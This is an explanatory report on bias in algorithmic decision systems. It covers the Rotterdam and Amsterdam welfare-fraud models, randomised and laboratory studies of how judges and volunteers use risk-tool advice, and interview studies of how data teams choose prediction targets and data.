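Lighthouse Reports asked dozens of authorities across Europe to disclose how such systems work. Only Rotterdam handed over both the code and the trained model. The city refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead. The reporters found that the web page containing the charts also held the individual records behind them, without names. Rotterdam confirmed that it had disclosed the records by accident.

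To isolate the effect of sex, the reporters made one copy of the records in which everyone was a man and another in which everyone was a woman, then scored both with the model. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be classed as high risk. Using the same method, the reporters found that people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be classed as high risk as people with good Dutch. Being young, having children and having money problems were also associated with higher scores. When the reporters combined several such traits into a profile of a migrant mother, she was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

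The model's 315 inputs included caseworkers' impressions of recipients, such as comments on their appearance. Caseworkers less often left comments under headings such as "attitude" for people with poor Dutch, and in one profile the reporters tested, the lack of comments slightly raised the score. A caseworker might write less simply because the conversation was difficult, but the model could still treat the missing comment as a sign of fraud.

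Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. Random checks had found irregularities, deliberate or not, in about 21% of recipients. If the 50% refers to an improvement on that rate, investigators would find irregularities in about 32 of every 100 people the model selected. Age influenced the score more than any other input, yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880.

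The reporters did not get the labels recording who had broken the rules, so they could show that the model flagged women more often, but not that it wrongly flagged them more often. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had found similar bias, which it could not remove despite changing the inputs four times. The city had suspended the model in 2021, two years before the investigation was published, although the Pulitzer Center credits the investigation with forcing the suspension.

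### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

Amsterdam began work on Smart Check in 2019, aware of the national scandal and of its own past use of a crude "Fraud Scorecard" that counted parenthood and sex as risk factors. The new model assessed only welfare applicants. Normally a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, but they can delay a payment the applicant needs. The city wanted the model to do the first screening so that investigators would bother fewer people and find errors more often. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

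The 15 inputs covered matters such as assets, income, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. Developers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can be a proxy for ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input. An employee can see, for example, that the number of addresses raised an applicant's score and her savings lowered it. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for investigation.

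According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flag, another would investigate and a third would decide on the benefit. The city also planned training against automation bias.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Explainability methods could show how it used these records, but not whether caseworkers had chosen the cases fairly. The city also admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. More than half the training cases had this label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in their ordinary work.

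### The welfare recipients' council

In late 2021 the developers presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop the project. It called the use of year of birth discriminatory, objected to the lack of democratic control, and thought it disproportionate to process everyone's data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

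The city removed age and some other inputs but carried on with the project. Its own account, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), presents the project as an example of working with a citizen panel, and says participation "played a crucial role" because the panel identified inputs that could discriminate. The panel did influence the inputs, but its main advice was about whether to build the system, and that advice was not binding. Elected city councillors had little more say at this stage, because they learned of the project in the month the city had set for the pilot to begin.

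### Bias before and after reweighting

Amsterdam first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports several fairness measures for the original model, and they give different impressions of how fair it was.

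| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Their false positive rate, in the third row, was about 70% higher, but flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants (last row). The figures also imply that 60% of the non-Dutch people in these records and 47% of the Dutch warranted investigation, so the records were not typical of ordinary applicants.

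People with a non-Western nationality fared worst, with nearly twice the risk of being wrongly flagged. The model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. Few organisations compare a model with the human process before introducing it, and without this comparison Amsterdam would not have known that its existing procedure was biased too.

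The developers responded by reweighting the training data, which makes some records count for more than others. Suppose the records contain 50 non-Western applicants, 30 of whom warranted investigation, and 50 Western applicants, 20 of whom did. A simple form of reweighting counts each of the 30 as 0.83 of a case and each of the 20 as 1.25 cases, so that both groups add up to 25. Among the applicants who did not warrant investigation, it counts each non-Western applicant as 1.25 cases and each Western applicant as 0.83. Half of each group then warrants investigation in the weighted records, so the model is less likely to associate nationality with error.

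With this correction, Western and non-Western applicants in a test on past applications were wrongly flagged at almost the same rate, and the city's internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality. Men were still wrongly flagged disproportionately often, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The share of flags that were wrong also became more unequal between groups, which illustrates the conflict between fairness measures.

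### The live pilot

Sometime between April and August 2023 (accounts differ on the date), the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction.

| | Group more often wrongly flagged, by nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Roughly equal | Men |
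| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged, which the city had not tested for.

The pilot may have been too small to establish how large these biases were. If half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the rate for women would be about 22% higher. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 15% of the time. The city's evaluation called the bias analysis inconclusive, which is compatible with the reporters' figures. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate.

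Accounts of the model's effectiveness conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that it mainly increased the number of investigations and was barely more likely than caseworkers to flag applications that warranted investigation. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives. The reporters published the aggregate figures behind their finding, so it is easier to check, but the comparison with caseworkers is weak. Pulitzer Center describes people reviewing the same applications alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports states that the model had fully replaced the old screening, which left the city without a live comparison.

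The threshold was probably part of the problem. A model trained on records in which more than half the cases warranted investigation will tend to score ordinary applicants too high, and with the threshold at 0.56 it flagged too many of them. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations but might not have removed the gaps between groups. Nobody has explained why those gaps reversed.

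### The errors nobody could count

The city could count false positives because investigators examined the people the model flagged, but it could not properly count false negatives. Applications the model did not flag went to ordinary benefits staff, who could still refer them for investigation but usually decided from the form and documents. If staff also missed a problem, the city paid the benefit and recorded no error.

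Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 applications and investigators find errors in 40 of them. If 30 of the other applications also contain errors, the model has caught 40 out of 70, or 57%. If 160 do, it has caught 40 out of 200, or 20%. The city's records could look the same in both cases, and they would not show whether the model missed errors more often for one group than for another.

The false positive rate is also uncertain, because calculating it requires knowing how many unflagged applications were in order. Amsterdam's preferred measure avoids this problem because it needs only the number of wrong flags and the total number of applicants. To find the missed errors, the city could have thoroughly investigated a random sample of unflagged applications, much as Rotterdam randomly selected some recipients for checks. But that would have meant intruding on people nobody suspected, which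 Smart Check was supposed to reduce.

### An audit at a distance

Amsterdam released the model and its code, but European data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports therefore wrote its own tests and sent them to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. The reporters believe this arrangement was the first of its kind. The totals were counts of right and wrong predictions, with applicants grouped in eight ways, such as by sex or citizenship. They covered each stage of the project and the model before and after reweighting.

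The method protects privacy but relies on the organisation being examined to run the tests honestly. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation, and its results largely matched the city's unpublished reports. But the city could not reproduce its split of the data into training and test sets, and some of its new figures differed from those it had published by more than rounding could explain.

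Totals also limit which questions outsiders can answer later. Separate counts for women and for non-Dutch applicants do not show how the model treated non-Dutch women. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality might leave migrant women worse off, or migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. The reporters had outcomes for Amsterdam but needed the city to run another test if they wanted to combine traits. They could do this freely with the Rotterdam data, although they didn't know who had broken the rules there.

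### Why the city stopped, and what people concluded

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

De Koning wanted another 12 months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping the pilot was also a decision to return to caseworkers, whom the city's own tests had shown to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. The objection is reasonable, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. But the objection is as much a reason to correct the caseworkers' bias as to resume the pilot.

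De Zwart thought the project was wrong however well the city carried it out, because officials had not shown that its benefits justified the risk of automating unequal treatment. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. So he was objecting to the use of predictions to decide whom to suspect, not to software itself. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said recipients had always known that the old process discriminated. She and other advocates wanted the city to address the rising cost of living and its own distrust of claimants, problems that a team caught in the solutionism trap would overlook. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green city councillor, worried that careful protocols had replaced a political debate about whether profiling was justified.

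Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser, said Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again, but city officials have not given up on algorithms in general. A month before the pilot ended, the municipality wrote that doing without algorithms altogether was neither possible nor desirable, and gave parking checks as an example of their benefits (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023).

The Dutch cases don't show whether a fair fraud model is possible. One failed pilot does not prove that a longer one would have failed. Besides the care taken over them, the three programmes differed in the benefits they covered, the recovery rules they operated under, and the kinds of evidence they left. They are also not a random sample, since one became known through a national scandal and the others because two cities were unusually willing to disclose their models. Nobody can therefore use them to estimate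 how often such systems fail in the Netherlands, let alone elsewhere.

The evidence is better on whether other people can speak for benefit recipients. In *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) asked 987 people in the United States and 1,462 in Britain to choose between a public servant and a faster AI program that wrongly rejected more claims. On a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program), claimants averaged about 6 points lower than other people in both countries. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in Britain, where they earned a bonus for accurate guesses. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) reported the same pattern among 3,249 people.

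The differences are modest, and the choices were hypothetical and concerned software that decides claims, whereas Smart Check only selected people for investigation. Even so, the British results are a warning to officials who hope to imagine claimants' views instead of asking for them. Knowing a claimant, or having claimed other benefits, did not detectably improve people's guesses about those views. Telling respondents that claimants could appeal to a human did not change their preferences either.

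Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) said it did so because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly. The city's explanation did not mention Smart Check. Until a new system is ready, the city will consult organisations that represent benefit recipients.

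## Experiments on people who decide with an algorithm's advice

An organisation can find out whether software changes its decisions by showing staff the software's advice in randomly chosen cases and withholding it in the rest. Researchers have done this in a Wisconsin court, and several teams have run similar comparisons with volunteers. These experiments test the assumption in the invented court example that judges override wrong flags more often in one group than in the other.

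### Volunteers who predict crime

In a typical laboratory study, members of the public read short profiles of defendants and predict who will reoffend. Some of them also see an algorithm's prediction. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews these studies together with research on real courts.

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), an experiment by Yiling Chen and Ben Green, participants who saw an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice lowered false positive rates for both Black and white defendants. Among high-risk defendants, however, its effect differed by race, which created a disparity.

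In another experiment from 2019, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing advice. How much this matters depends on which predictions change. If two groups are the same size and every change shifts the gap between them in the same direction, changing 7% of predictions can widen or narrow that gap by up to 14 percentage points.

### How much evidence people require

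Advice can change the kind of mistakes people make without changing how many. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people in Britain to solve puzzles by deciding whether a theme was present among 16 words. Some worked alone. Others received a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, with or without extra help such as an explanation. Another group could explore the evidence with AI tools but received no recommendation.

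Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which measures people's ability to tell true cases from false ones (sensitivity) separately from the amount of evidence they need before they say yes (the criterion). Let *H* be the share of true cases a person identifies and *F* the false positive rate. The function *Z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity is *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*), and the criterion is −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]. Someone with a lower criterion says yes on weaker evidence.

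Two invented fraud investigators can be equally sensitive but have different criteria:

| | Investigator A | Investigator B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claimants accused | 69% | 84% |
| Honest claimants accused | 16% | 31% |
| Sensitivity | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Criterion | 0.25 | −0.25 |

If half the claims are fraudulent, both investigators are right about 77% of the time, but B accuses nearly twice as many honest people.

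In the experiment, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Compared with working alone, receiving a recommendation lowered people's criterion by 0.19, and receiving a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same criterion as those who worked alone, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who received only a recommendation. Knowing more about the task improved people's performance but did not affect their criterion.

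A lower criterion was not necessarily worse here, because people working alone were very reluctant to say yes. The experiment did not measure fairness, since word puzzles have no protected groups. It does show that a welfare office checking only accuracy could miss a rise in false accusations.

### Showing people a model's bias

People might correct a model's bias if they could see it. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole to fictional candidates adapted from the COMPAS records, with criminal histories balanced across race and sex. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with AI advice, and some with advice and a chart of the model's racial bias. The researchers simulated both the advice and the charts, and the advice was right only half the time.

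For each participant, Daish and colleagues calculated the difference between the shares of Black and white candidates denied parole, regardless of which was larger. The average gap was 27 percentage points when participants worked alone, 19 with the algorithm's advice, and 14 with advice and a chart. They concluded that the charts made decisions fairer.

However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with charts, and so few decisions can produce large gaps by chance. Someone who tossed a coin for every candidate would be unbiased but might still deny parole to three of four Black candidates and one of four white ones. The last row of the table shows the average gap that coin tosses would produce.

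| | Alone | With advice | With advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average gap by race (points) | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Average gap by sex (points) | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Average gap from coin tosses (points) | 27.3 | 19.6 | 14.0 |

The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and judged that having unequal numbers of decisions in each condition would not matter. But the coin-toss figures match the racial gaps almost exactly, so the fall from 27 to 14 points is poor evidence that the charts reduced bias. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers would be a better test.

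### The Wisconsin trial

The best evidence from a real court comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, uses a person's age and criminal history, but not race or sex, to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial. A second formula uses the scores to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court. A judicial officer called a commissioner makes the decision.

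From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the scores in every case but gave them to the commissioner only when the case number ended in an even digit. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed the first 1,891 cases, about 40% of the total. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reanalysed a slightly updated version of the same data.

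| | Advice withheld | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the advice | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond, against advice to set cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail, against advice to give a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Decisions matched the algorithm's advice 70% of the time when the commissioner had not seen it, and showing the advice raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly report the 70% as how often judges who received the advice followed it. The overall share of decisions requiring cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2% without the advice and 25.6% with it, so the advice mainly affected who had to pay.

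Advice may matter most in borderline cases. The Associated Press (2019) described a Dane County hearing for a man who had three pending misdemeanour cases, one involving violence against his fiancée, and had missed a court date. The commissioner called the case "a close call", followed the assessment and ordered a signature bond.

To judge whether the advice improved decisions, researchers had to deal with the selective labels problem, since nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Because cases were randomly assigned, the two groups should contain about the same share, *q*, of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond. Some of these people receive a signature bond, and researchers can count them. The others receive cash bail they didn't need. The share given needless cash bail is therefore *q* minus the share who received a signature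 bond and committed no crime. Nobody knows *q*, but it cancels out when one group's figure is subtracted from the other's, so researchers can compare errors between the groups without knowing how many there are.

In Imai and colleagues' data, 494 of the 943 people in the group without advice (52.4%) received a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) in the group with advice. By this simple calculation, the advice reduced needless bail by 0.7 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fuller analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in error rates overall, by race or by sex.

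The trial was less sensitive to differences between groups than to overall effects. Splitting the interim cases by race and by whether the commissioner saw the advice leaves about 440 to 500 in each group. By a rough calculation, the margin of error for the difference between the advice's effects on white and non-white people is about nine percentage points. The full trial would reduce that to about six. The trial could therefore miss a gap as large as the one in the invented court.

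Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the advice widened the gap between men and women. The advice seemed to make decisions more lenient for women at all levels of risk and harsher for higher-risk men. But the sample included only 400 women, and the estimate relies on the assumption that the researchers had recorded everything relevant that the commissioner knew. They had not recorded the police account of the incident, which the commissioner read, or what the commissioner sometimes heard about the person's job and family. The later analysis did not need this assumption.

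Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the PSA had made the decisions. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, well above the commissioner's rate, and would have imposed needless bail more often, particularly on non-white people. The language model Llama 3, given the same information, was also harsher than the commissioner. Following the PSA's advice more closely would probably have made decisions in this court worse.

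Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, reported on the full trial. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, the advice reduced the share given signature bonds from 58% to 45%. However, across all risk scores, 28% of people whose cases included the advice committed a new crime, compared with 27% of those whose cases did not. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness also did not differ significantly.

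Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations. The scores may have separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly, and bail may have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, setting cash bail for 13 more of every 100 people would stop fewer than one of them from misbehaving, provided those 13 were no more likely than average to be deterred. A more accurate tool could identify more of the people whom bail deters, but they would still be only about 5% of the total. The trial was therefore a better test of whether advice changes decisions than of whether accurate predictions can reduce crime.

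### Which recommendations judges override

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003 to help keep low-risk people out of prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges often departed from its recommendations. Age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient departures, while Black people received longer sentences. This is the kind of pattern assumed for the invented court. It may reflect racial bias, but judges also know facts about a case that researchers cannot see.

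Stevenson and Doleac also estimated that if judges had always followed the recommendations to keep people out of prison, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but slightly more would have reoffended. The estimate assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges were good at spotting the more dangerous people among those with the same score, the increase in reoffending would be larger.

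Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, also summarised in the review, studied 62 bail judges and found that some improved on an algorithm's recommendations while others did worse. The bail system assigned cases at random, so each judge had a similar mix of defendants and their decisions could be compared. A minority of studies can make this comparison. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not especially useful for predicting misconduct. Both groups used information that the algorithm lacked, but the better judges seem to have chosen more relevant facts.

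Anwar, Engberg and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2024) found in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* that judges differed widely in how often they followed a tool's recommendation to release someone. Fifteen per cent of judges followed this advice less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges who often followed it released over three times as many people as those who seldom did, with no difference in reoffending. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the advice more.

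Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the stricter judges followed the tool more often, detention and racial disparities would fall without harming public safety. But judges can agree with a tool without being influenced by it, as the Wisconsin figures show. A lenient judge will often agree with advice to release people anyway, so part of the difference may reflect leniency. The conclusion also depends on how harsh the tool is. Following advice to release people can reduce detention, but following the PSA in Dane County would have meant more cash bail.

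### Why laboratory and court results differ

Volunteers in laboratory studies usually see only a few facts, often the same ones the algorithm uses. Judges also hear from lawyers, read police reports and may have years of experience, so a score is a smaller part of what they know. They may also consider matters other than risk, such as what punishment a crime deserves. Judges seldom get immediate feedback, but volunteers in one well-known laboratory study learned after each prediction whether they were right. Later studies without this feedback found much lower accuracy.

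Laboratory studies may exaggerate the influence of advice because volunteers have little else to go on. The Wisconsin results fit this explanation, as do those from Virginia, where the tool's influence declined over time. Alternatively, advice may have similar effects in court that are harder to detect. Researchers can compare every volunteer's prediction with a known outcome, but they cannot do the same for a judge's decision to jail someone. Court studies may also have too few cases to find differences between racial groups.

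Reviews of earlier court studies are inconclusive. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 analysis of 22 studies, which found that risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. In a court that had been jailing 40% of people, that would mean jailing about 30%, though they call the reduction small. The estimate is unreliable because more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias. A 2024 review of 21 articles found little evidence that the tools affected racial disparities, and it also reported a shortage of good studies.

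The first interpretation is more convincing for the average effect of advice in courts like Dane County's, where a randomised trial found modest changes in decisions and none in outcomes. The trial is evidence against claims that risk scores have greatly improved or greatly damaged pretrial justice. It is much weaker evidence about race, and it does not apply to software that rejects job applicants before a recruiter sees them.

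Small average effects are also compatible with the socio-technical argument about guarantees. Dane County's commissioners departed from the PSA's advice in about a quarter of the cases in which they saw it, so the PSA's own error rates could not describe the court's decisions, whether the departures made those decisions fairer or less fair.

### What human review can correct

A reviewer can correct an algorithm when they have relevant information that the algorithm lacks and know how to use it. The better judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study met both conditions, but many reviewers do not. In the New York bail data, judges gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offences and jailing low-risk people accused of serious ones. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did, probably because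 it applied their habits more consistently.

Reviewers cannot easily notice a bias that appears only across many cases. A doctor who sees one patient's risk score cannot tell that the algorithm generally underestimates illness in Black patients, and the hospital's doctors did little to correct that bias. Reviewers also cannot correct errors in cases that never reach them, such as applications that Amsterdam's model wrongly failed to flag and staff then approved.

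The way an organisation sets up the review also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. People accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for each error they found. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more mistakes. The task was very different from judging a defendant, but the results suggest that if judges had to explain every override in writing, the extra work could discourage them from correcting the tool when it is wrong.

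Having reviewers reach their own view before they see the advice may help. In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants made legal judgements based on witness testimony. When the AI's assessment was wrong, participants who had already made a judgement were more accurate than those who saw the assessment first. When the assessment was right, seeing it first seemed to improve accuracy in the first experiment, but the difference was not significant in the second, larger one. Judging first also takes time, and the call-centre company wanted software because its recruiters could not read every application.

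## Studies of how companies make design and data decisions

Audits of finished software seldom reveal why its developers chose a particular prediction target or dataset. To find out, researchers have joined data science teams and interviewed people who build models.

### From a good lead to a credit score above 500

Problem formulation means turning a broad aim into something a model can predict. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) followed this work at an American company they call DataVector. One of the two researchers worked on its data science team for six months in 2017 and conducted more than 50 interviews.

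The project was for CarCorp, a subsidiary that sells car dealers the details of people who want a car loan but have poor credit or a short credit history. The industry calls each of these people a "lead". CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of its leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

Nobody had defined the quality of a lead. Some staff thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and narrowed this to whether the dealer could finance the person's purchase. Because dealers had different rules for approving loans, the first version of the task was to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve a loan.

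A model that matched people to dealers would have to learn from the dealers' past decisions. CarCorp processed close to two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told it which ones they had approved, since they had little to gain from doing so. Its data scientists said they could not do the matching without these records.

The business analysts knew that dealers relied heavily on credit scores. American law barred CarCorp from obtaining exact scores without each person's consent, but the company had approximate ranges for about a tenth of its leads, so the team tried to predict the range for everyone else. The ranges came from several suppliers and overlapped; one supplier might use 476–525 and another 451–500. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of getting a loan, so the team reduced the ranges to two classes, above and below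 500, and now defined a good lead as a person in the higher class.

People in the 476–525 range could belong to either class, and the team's best attempt to separate them was only slightly more accurate than chance. Free tax data for each postal district did not help. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian but could not tell whether it would help without buying it first, and the project stopped two months later.

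The two versions of the task would have treated borrowers differently. Suppose one applicant has a score of 480, but one dealer has often lent to people like her. Another has a score of 520, but dealers have usually turned down people from his neighbourhood. The matching model would send the first applicant to that dealer and might rate the second as a poor prospect everywhere. The credit-score model would discard the first and send the second to dealers. Passi and Barocas argue that either version could be fairer, because matching gives more borrowers a chance, while the credit-score version may introduce dealers to people they used to overlook.

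The team never explicitly debated the ethics of its system. It changed the target because it lacked records of dealers' decisions, and it settled on a cutoff of 500 partly because this made the data easier to handle.

CarCorp never used the model, so the study can't show any effect on borrowers. Passi and Barocas chose the project because problem formulation was especially visible in it, though they saw similar dynamics in several others. The study is good evidence that a team can change a target variable several times without discussing fairness, but it does not show how often this happens.

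### Making do with the available data

More recent interviews suggest that CarCorp's approach was not unusual. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, asked 15 data scientists in education and health care how they chose target variables. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things out of whatever is at hand. The interviewees typically started with the data they had, tried a target, and adjusted or replaced it if it didn't work.

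Practitioners wanted a target variable that measured the right thing, but they also wanted it to be predictable, simple, cheap to maintain and usable elsewhere. They were often flexible about whether it measured the right thing and stricter about accuracy. One practitioner would proceed with a project only if the model reached an AUC of at least 0.7. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the predicted trait than to a randomly chosen person without it, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

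A rule like this can lead a team to choose the worse target. Suppose a school wants to find pupils who need extra help. A model reaches an AUC of 0.68 when it predicts the results of a careful assessment of need, and 0.75 when it predicts which pupils teachers will refer. A team with a cutoff of 0.7 would choose referrals, even if teachers tended to overlook struggling pupils from one group.

Data scientists also borrowed targets and measures from earlier projects. One suggested predicting whether university applicants would achieve a grade average above 3.0 because other admissions teams had done so. This borrowing could help explain how a flawed target such as medical cost spreads through an industry. Another interviewee, who managed an essay-scoring tool, adopted the most common measure of accuracy and found that the resulting model never gave the top mark, even though some students rewrote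 their essays dozens of times trying to get it.

The interviewees cared about these problems. A developer of a mathematics tutoring platform thought more testing would take time from pupils' lessons, and so accepted an imperfect measure. The developer said that university admissions might call for a stricter standard.

### Data cascades

A well-chosen target is of little use if the records are poor. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people who built AI for purposes such as cancer diagnosis, farming and credit. Twenty-three worked in or on India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. More than half worked at startups.

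The researchers, all at Google, use the term "data cascades" for "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues". One Indian team built a model to predict where poachers would strike. The team had missed most past attacks when collecting its data, and learned this only after wildlife patrollers disputed the model's predictions. Following the model could have concentrated patrols in a few places and left poachers free to move elsewhere.

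Of the 53 interviewees, 49 (92%) had experienced at least one cascade, and 24 (45%) had experienced two or more on a single project. The table shows how many interviewees reported each cause.

| Cause | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | United States (16) | All (53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable physical conditions | 13 | 6 | 10 | 29 |
| Too little expertise in the subject | 11 | 8 | 4 | 23 |
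| Conflicting incentives | 7 | 8 | 2 | 17 |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 |

Developers ran into trouble when they trained models on clean data and used them in messy physical settings. Specks of dust on images could make a model for detecting eye disease fail, and wind could move a traffic camera enough to make its software fail. Such faults sometimes took two or three years to appear. A medical robotics team lost four months of data because of poor documentation. Another team was able to diagnose a fault and keep much of its dataset because its field notes recorded details as small as the time of a lunch break.

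Interviewees gave several reasons why data work had low status. Publishing a new model could lead to citations and jobs, while improvements to data were hard to measure and brought little recognition. University courses used tidy practice datasets, but 74% of interviewees had to collect data from scratch. Clients wanted impressive results quickly and were reluctant to pay for careful collection.

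The people who recorded the data often had even less reason to record it well. A community health worker in India earned 3,000 rupees a month whether or not she entered good data, and eventually lost motivation. Doctors and wildlife patrollers had to fit data collection around their main jobs. Like CarCorp's dealers, they supplied information that mainly benefited someone else.

Some cascades could directly cause disparate outcomes. For example, an engineer who built a writing tool for students had not considered its effect on students from low-income families or those who wrote in different styles of English. But many of the failures, such as a traffic camera that has moved, could affect everyone, so the 92% doesn't estimate how many systems are unfair. It also counts people, whom the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts, rather than the share of AI projects that go wrong.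 The pandemic prevented the researchers from watching teams at work, so they relied on what people told them. The regional differences are suggestive at most, since some of the American figures represent only two people.

### What product teams lacked in 2018

For an earlier study specifically about fairness, *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten large companies and surveyed another 267 practitioners. Only 21% of survey respondents said their team prioritised fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", and 36% said "not at all". Most interviewees received no reward for working on fairness, and many did so on their own initiative.

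Teams often discovered problems through customers' complaints or news reports. One software engineer said you find out "if someone raises hell online". Interviewees wanted standard ways to look for problems before launch, like those their companies already had for security. They also wanted fairness measures suited to their products. Most published measures dealt with decisions such as hiring or bail and were hard to apply to a chatbot or a search engine.

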